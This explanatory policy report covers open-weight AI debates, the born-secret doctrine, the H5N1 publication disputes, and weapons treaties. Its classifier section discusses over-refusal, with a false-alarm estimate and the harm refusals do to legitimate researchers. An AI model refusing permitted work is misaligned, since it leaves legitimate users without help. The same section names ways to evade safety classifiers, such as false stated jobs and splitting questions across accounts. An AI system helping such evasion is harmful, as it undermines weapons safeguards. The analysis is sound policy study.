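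Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised suppliers. Chip smuggling does show that export controls create a black market. But he also relies on a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. The behaviour of office workers who break company policy is weak evidence of what a weapons maker would do if the best weights were unavailable.

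He would rather let the weights circulate and build controls into the chips that run them, so that a chip could report or block certain work. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness. But Ansari's review found that reliable versions of these controls are years away. They also would not affect the chips people already own or the small models that run on a laptop.

Critics of restriction make the more practical objection that a ban would not work. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. He is surely right about models at the level of today's open ones. The leading open-weight models in September were Chinese, so an American ban would not have removed them from the internet.

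The objection is much weaker for a model that is well ahead of everything people can download. Its weights are not yet circulating, and only its developer can publish them. In September 2026 a handful of companies had such models, few enough for a government to deal with individually. A law could require these companies to test a model for specific dangers before publishing it, and to withhold the weights if it failed. The AI Act already requires the developers of the largest models to assess systemic risks, though it doesn't ban them from publishing. The American rule protected the lead of these models against theft but let their owners end it by publishing the weights.

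Even a model that passes its tests may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. A developer can first offer access to the model over the internet and see what customers manage to do with it. If nothing alarming has happened after six months, and open models have caught up, publishing the weights will add little danger. The wait would harm researchers and poorer countries, but much less than never getting the weights at all.

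## Controlling dangerous knowledge

The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte and need chips to run, but instructions for making a weapon may take up only a few pages, and someone who has read them can pass them on from memory. Governments and companies have still tried to control this kind of knowledge. American nuclear law restricts a whole subject. When two influenza papers caused alarm in 2011, officials and scientific advisers judged the manuscripts individually. AI developers now check each question a customer asks.

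### Secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes "Restricted Data" secret from the moment it is created. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The lawyer Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government does not have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

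The rule can therefore apply to someone who has never seen a secret document. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government classified his work.

The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter, not on an amount or a purpose. Purpose matters only in prosecutions for passing the data on. Prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States, or had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the data to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

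### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons plants with official permission, interviewed staff, and worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, wanted to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy didn't work. Its editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy, refused to remove the technical parts, and told officials that they would publish unless a court stopped them. The government sued on 8 March 1979.

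In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. He found that it contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting years on wrong approaches. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

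The magazine replied that Morland had used only public information. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could work out the same things from an encyclopedia article. Warren answered that it takes skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together, so an article can reveal something new even if parts of it are public. He was probably right, but his argument makes the rule very hard to limit, because nobody can tell in advance which combination of public facts is a secret.

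Over the following months, the secrecy broke down. A researcher working for the magazine's allies found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake. Other scientists complained that the government had confirmed in its court papers that Morland's design was largely correct. Then Chuck Hansen, a Californian programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers.

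Officials classified the letter and obtained a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but a paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The editor put the magazine's legal costs at $150,000.

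The injunction had delayed the article by about six months. It bound the magazine and its writer but could not stop others from reaching similar conclusions. No higher court ruled on the case, so it remains unclear whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Publication did less damage than Warren feared, partly for the reason he himself had given. A reader of the article would still have needed a large industry and a supply of fissile material, and governments could keep control of both even after they lost control of the information.

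### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

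The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others make the virus. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

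Three months later the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the 18 voting members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further corrections. By then the scientists had clarified their results, and the board had received unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature.

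The majority concluded that the revised papers would not allow anyone to do serious harm soon, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority interpreted Fouchier's data differently. They thought his altered virus might be as dangerous as the original and that the existing surveillance system could not make much use of his results.

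Nobody doubted that both teams had peaceful aims, so the board did not need a purpose test. Its members had to predict what strangers might do with the information, and the 18 specialists could not agree, although they had the same manuscripts.

They did agree that the government urgently needed a secure way to give sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need for them. No such system existed in 2012, and the board noted that creating one would raise difficult legal questions. Without such a system, removing details from a paper withheld them from public health laboratories as well as from terrorists.

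Members also thought that reviewers should deal with such risks early in a project. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference in Malta three months before the board gave its first advice.

### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government had its own reasons to worry about Fouchier's paper but no law on dangerous publications. It saw an export licence as the only tool available, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, slides by the political scientist van der Bruggen (2015). European rules require a licence to send listed pathogens, or detailed technology for working with them, outside the European Union. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported in March 2012 that Henk Bleker, a Dutch state secretary, thought he could prevent publication by refusing a licence.

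Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. He risked up to six years in prison if he published without permission, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, and his paper appeared in June.

His medical centre challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in the summer of 2015. It held that the centre had no case because it had already received the licence, so it did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand one.

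The dispute was partly about the purpose of the research, because the European export rules exempt basic science. Fouchier claimed the exemption, but at other times he described his work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which van der Bruggen thought inconsistent. An aim like finding a vaccine helps to justify having a microbe under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but it counted against Fouchier under the export rules because it made his work look like applied research.

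In CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, he also objected that the list of pathogens did not name H7N9, another bird flu strain of concern, and that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits. Officials could reduce the paperwork by exempting routine studies, but they would then have to decide which studies were routine. By omitting H7N9, the list showed the same weakness as the chemical schedules, which did not include the Novichok agents in 2018.

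Borders are also a poor basis for controlling information. Van der Bruggen said that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no export licence, although readers on other continents could see it within minutes. He also found it faintly ridiculous to ask for one before giving a conference talk or sending an email.

### What the treaties already forbid

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) restrict what people may do with knowledge, though neither lists forbidden facts. Both ban the development of weapons, so a state can break either treaty before it has produced any. The CWC also forbids each party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. The BWC's clause on assistance is narrower, since it mentions help for states and international organisations but not for individuals, but another article requires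 each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory.

These rules bind scientists, magazines and AI companies only through national law. The American statute in Carol Anne Bond's case, for example, also bans helping someone else to break it.

An engineer who tells a weapons team how to fix its production process is plainly assisting it, even if the advice is in a textbook. A published paper is much harder to describe as assistance, because its author is not writing for any particular weapons maker and most readers have peaceful aims. The treaties don't specify how much a helper must know about the recipient's plans. But if assistance required no such knowledge, nearly every chemistry textbook would be a violation, and both treaties encourage the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

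An answer from an AI system has features of both publication and assistance. The system writes it for one person, as an engineer does when giving advice, but the developer usually knows as little about that person as a publisher knows about a reader. The case for calling the answer assistance is strongest when the user has typed out a plan to poison people and the system helps anyway. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the developer counts as knowing what the user typed.

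### Judging one question at a time

AI developers' usage policies forbid customers from using their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers train the models to refuse requests for help with this, and often add a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to break the policy. If the likelihood is high enough, the system can withhold the answer or alert staff.

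One such classifier covers nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, began testing whether a model from the AI company Anthropic would reveal dangerous information, according to *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024). *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reports that the agency and Anthropic announced a classifier for spotting dangerous conversations in August 2025. The agency's specialists drew up a list of warning signs, and the classifier correctly sorted 96% of conversations in a test with 300 artificial prompts, according to CDO Magazine. Anthropic now uses it in its Claude models.

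This resembles the general-purpose criterion, which requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit a permitted purpose. A classifier assesses whether the subject and the amount of detail fit a harmless purpose. A student revising for an exam might well ask why uranium can sustain a chain reaction, but would not need the working dimensions of a bomb.

The classifier has much less evidence than an inspector at the ink plant, though, because it can use only the conversation. A user can invent a job at a vaccine company, or divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. Developers therefore can't rely on stated purposes and may refuse some detailed questions from everyone, so for those subjects the filter works more like a list than a judgment of purpose.

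Refusals hinder legitimate researchers most, because their questions are often the same as an attacker's. A scientist who asks how a virus might escape a vaccine could be trying to improve the vaccine. Refusals may also push these researchers towards open-weight models.

Even an accurate filter can stop far more innocent users than dangerous ones. Suppose that half of the 300 test prompts were harmless and the classifier passed all 150. The true rate of false alarms could still be almost 2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If 20 in every million conversations about nuclear subjects came from weapons makers, a filter that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about

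0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

harmless conversations, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. The real figures may be much better. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*, a summary by an auditing firm, reports that in early use the classifier caught the company's own test attacks without blocking legitimate discussions of nuclear policy or energy. But those are the company's results, and outsiders would need the number of conversations to judge them.

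American developers may have a legal reason to be strict. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI answer explaining how to build a nuclear weapon could count as Restricted Data even if the model had assembled it entirely from public sources, as Morland had. The weights of an open-weight model might be secret too, but with a closed model the secrecy might be limited to the answer, because the developer can filter outputs. Their argument is a reasonable reading of Warren's opinion, but his decision does not bind other courts. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if an ordinary person's AI system can reconstruct the secrets.

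### Novices in a laboratory

Information is useful to weapons makers only if they can act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

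The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so filters did not limit anyone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The result is also compatible with a substantial benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

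There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

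The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The clearest finding is that 144 of the 153 people across both groups failed, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Written advice did not give them the practical skill they needed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers when people asked which genetic material to order, and novices were unlikely to notice.

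The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because the laboratory already had the equipment and materials. Real novices would have to obtain those themselves, and suppliers or police might notice. The trial was harder in other respects, because participants could not study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Warren made a similar distinction when he worried about a medium-sized country rather than a man in a basement. The models tested are now more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into virologists in the summer of 2025, but it does not rule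 out AI doing so later.

### Different data for different users

Several recent proposals would create the kind of restricted access that the influenza board wanted in 2012. They concern AI models that biologists train on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. If its developer had suitable data, such a model might learn to predict which changes would make a virus spread more easily.

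*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with stricter rules for more dangerous data. It argues that data may be one of the most effective things to control when computing power and software are widely available. The rules apply only to newly created data, which is sensible because nobody can recall data or model weights once they are published.

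*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, review the restrictions regularly, and leave almost all other biological data open.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to the finished tools. The developer would assess how dangerous a tool was, decide who had a legitimate reason to use it, and verify users' identities. It could also monitor how they used the tool. This would give the developer better evidence of purpose than a sentence typed into a chat window, and researchers who passed the checks might face fewer refusals.

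Access controls can slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises this problem for the data levels. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and an American team settled on the design of its vaccine about two days later. A week of identity checks would have been a serious delay. Emergency exceptions could help, but officials would have to grant them early in the outbreak, when they knew least about the virus.

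It is also unclear how much data the rules would need to cover. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls this a key open question and asks whether covering data on human pathogens would be enough. If a model could learn the same things from data on animal viruses, a rule limited to human pathogens would fail, and a rule broad enough to prevent this would restrict a great deal of ordinary biology.

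Restrictions could also shut out scientists in poorer countries who lack a famous university to vouch for them. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is building an AI system for designing vaccines. It wants clear access criteria, written in advance, so that responsible users anywhere can use the system. It discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

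In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) presents managed access partly as a way to share more data. American biological data are held in separate collections that don't work well together, and a common system with known rules could make them easier to combine. That benefit is more likely for data that institutions now keep to themselves than for data that anyone can already download.

Checks on users are also weak against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He could easily have proved that he had a legitimate job.
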